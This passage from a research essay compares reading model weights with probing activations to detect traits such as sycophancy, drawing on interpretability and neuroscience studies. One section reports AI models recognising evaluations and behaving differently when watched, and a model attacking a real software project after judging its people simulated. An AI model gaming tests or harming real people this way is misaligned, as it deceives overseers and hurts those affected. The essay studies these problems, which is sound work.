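From the weights alone, Claude first found that the size of the difference between the models couldn't show which was the sycophant. It then calculated each head's OV circuit and measured how strongly the head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3", compared with random tokens. In one model, several late heads copied labels much more strongly. Claude took this as evidence that the model was the sycophant, because a sycophant has to read the suggested label and repeat it. Claude's confidence stayed near 70% because an honest model also has to output a label.

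When Claude had access to attention patterns, it needed only two to four of its 15 calls. It wrote multiple-choice questions containing a suggestion and checked which tokens each head attended to just before the answer. In one session, it found a head with 61–69% of its attention on the suggested letter. On Kundu's own prompts, the heads Claude named this way ranked first or second of 72 by how much more the sycophant attended to the suggestion.

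The row of failures under "weights alone" looks worse than it is. Claude had claimed that those heads copy labels, but the test measured only where the heads attend, which can't show what they output. The heads did attend to the suggestion more in the sycophant, at about 8% against 1–3%, but the difference was below the required margin. Kundu didn't ablate the heads, so nobody knows whether they matter. Passing the attention test wouldn't prove that a head causes the flattery either. Patching the head's output from one model of the pair into the other would be a better test.

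The perfect scores also rest on little evidence. There were only three pairs, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Claude named the same head both times it examined a pair in the same way, so its two attempts were hardly independent. The shared embeddings made it possible to read the heads in terms of labels, which were easy to look for because about half of the multiple-choice questions used letters and half used numbers. The honest models had also learned little. They answered 23–29% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Claude was therefore separating models that copy the user from models that don't, which is easier than separating flattery from good judgement.

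In the original study, GPT-6 Astra picked the wrong model in all four attempts from weights alone, but the right one in all three pairs when it could see attention patterns. It is unclear whether Astra had the embeddings, so the difference between its results and Claude's may reflect what each model received more than its ability. Attention patterns made both models' answers more reliable, and they also gave Claude a location that someone could check.

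### Wiring diagrams in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a similar choice between mapping a brain's connections and recording its activity. In 1986, White and colleagues published a wiring diagram, or connectome, of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Chalfie and colleagues had already used the wiring in 1985 to identify neurons that could make the worm back away from a touch, and then killed particular neurons with a laser to confirm their causal role.

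But four decades later, researchers still can't predict the worm's behaviour from the diagram. It shows which neurons touch, but not reliably how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Neurons also signal through chemicals that spread beyond the connections. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals differed from what models based on anatomy predicted, partly because of this chemical signalling.

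A weight file is much more detailed than the worm's wiring diagram because it contains the exact strength and sign of every connection, and the code specifies how each unit responds. The worm is therefore weak evidence that reading weights must fail. However, neither the diagram nor the weights and code record which inputs matter or what the intermediate signals stand for.

Research on flies shows that a wiring diagram can help predict neural activity when researchers know what the circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network with the measured connections between 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-vision pathways. The wiring diagram left 734 properties of the cells and connections unknown, so the team trained only those until the network could detect motion in videos.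 Although the network was not trained on recordings from flies, its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, including which cells respond to which direction of motion.

The researchers had to guess the circuit's function correctly, and they made their predictions by running the model they had built. They also found that the method is more likely to work when neurons have few connections, as they do in real brains. Ordinary transformers, unlike weight-sparse ones, connect almost everything to everything.

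In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, using its connectome and predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit. The simulation wasn't trained on any task, but it predicted which neurons respond to the taste of sugar and help trigger feeding. Experiments on flies supported many of its predictions.

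In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) gave two artificial networks identical connections but different properties for the individual neurons. The connections alone often did little to constrain the activity, but adding recordings from a small subset of neurons could be enough to predict the rest. This is encouraging for someone inspecting an AI model, because it suggests that a few recordings can be very informative when the connections are known.

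### Findings hold for the inputs tried

A description based on running the model can fail when the text changes. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a case in which researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern. On a different collection of text, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence.

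After months of work, a DeepMind team identified parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, that are involved in one task. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance, so other parts must also contribute.

Reading the weights sometimes covers cases that no permitted run reaches. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra converted recurrent networks that perform counting into networks of a different design. The new networks matched the originals' outputs at every step of sequences about a million steps long, although a single permitted run covered at most 4,096 steps. Astra also passed all 448 tasks in which the supplied weights alone determine the answer. As the tasks became harder, its success rate stayed at 100% on constructed weights but fell on weights learned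 through training.

### Parts that cover for each other

Ablation can also make an important part look useless. Wang and colleagues removed the heads that normally copy "Mary" to the output, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which usually contribute little, had taken over the copying.

Researchers call this self-repair, and some of it happens without spare heads. Suppose the final stream would raise a logit by 10, with 4 of that coming from one head, and normalisation then divides by 2. The logit is 5, and removing the head would lower it to 3 if the divisor stayed the same. But removing the head also makes the stream smaller, so normalisation divides by only 1.8, and the logit is 6/1.8 = 3.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this rescaling can undo up to 30% of a head's direct effect,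 and that self-repair varies a lot between texts and sometimes overcorrects.

Testing parts one at a time can also hide parts that matter. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce an answer, removing just one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Patching one head's output from a normal run into a run where both have failed shows that it works. If the answer needs both heads, removing either one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't fix it. An inspector should therefore try both removing and restoring parts, and preferably test some combinations.

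Even a correct ablation result can lead to a wrong explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s chip running three video games. They disabled one transistor at a time and found some whose loss stopped only *Donkey Kong* from starting. Those transistors do basic operations that happened to matter for that game and not for the other two, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are dedicated to *Donkey Kong*.

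### Models that recognise tests

Another weakness of running a capable language model is that it may work out that someone is testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

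There is some evidence that models not only consider that a situation might be a test but also behave differently when they do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Claude models in an environment that tempts them to take shortcuts. Telling the models in one added line that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results come from one environment after a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

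*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did. Correct and false descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. A test can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is, so an inspector can't correct for the effect by assuming that it always makes the model look safer.

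Models also mistake real situations for tests. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model seems to believe nothing is real.

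Looking inside a running model helps with part of this. Anthropic says Mythos 5 doesn't always put its awareness of tests into words, so people who read only its text will miss some of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used interpretability tools on Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But the company says little, cheema complains, about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

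A model can't detect a test that consists of reading its weights, because the model isn't running. This advantage of static inspection is so far mostly theoretical. The sycophancy experiment is one of the few cases where someone identified a model's disposition from its weights, and the models in that experiment had only 270 million weights and an exaggerated fault.

### Does either approach scale?

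Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the attempt to explain models through neurons and circuits is misguided. If they are right, that counts against reading weights as much as against tracing activations. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to hold in their heads. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary also leaves out the rare cases, where many of the risks are.

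Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's poor results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind gave them lower priority in 2025. Models also largely keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across many neurons and use those patterns to steer the model.

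That alternative also requires running the model, so its results depend on the inputs used, and the model may recognize that it is being tested. The argument about length is strong against a complete explanation but much weaker against answers to narrow questions. For example, Claude didn't need to explain all of Gemma to find the attention head that attends to the user's suggestion. The critics seem right, though, that a narrow answer can't replace a complete explanation for rare cases.

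A month before the article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the optimistic case, hoping for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott answer that an MRI scan shows which regions are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. Defenders of the field have responded in different ways. Nanda's team at DeepMind conceded part of the criticism in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), turning from full reverse engineering to problems where they could measure whether interpretability helps. Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* and cited their circuits as progress. Those circuits are the best evidence for Gao's position, but they come from small models built to be readable.

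### Which method for which question

On current evidence, the better method depends on what the inspector wants to know:

| Question | Better method | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model file contain a program that runs on loading? | Static | Loading the file to find out could start the program |
| Does a small network's output stay within limits for every input in a range? | Static | Tests can't cover a continuous range |
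| Which weights changed between two versions of a model? | Static | Subtraction finds all of them |
| Which tokens would a first-layer head copy if it attended to them? | Static | The OV circuit covers the whole vocabulary |
| What does a neuron in the middle of a network respond to? | Running | The file has no labels for it |
| Which strong connections does the model use on real text? | Running | The file doesn't record which features occur together |
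| Does a particular head cause a particular answer? | Running | Patching or ablation tests it directly |
| Which of two fine-tuned models is sycophantic? | Running, narrowly | Both worked for Claude, but only attention patterns worked for Astra |
| Does a model have a backdoor with an unknown trigger? | Unsettled | Weight comparisons work on some small models, but so do checks of output probabilities |
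| How will a large model behave in ordinary use? | Running | Nobody can yet predict this from weights, though the model may recognise a test |
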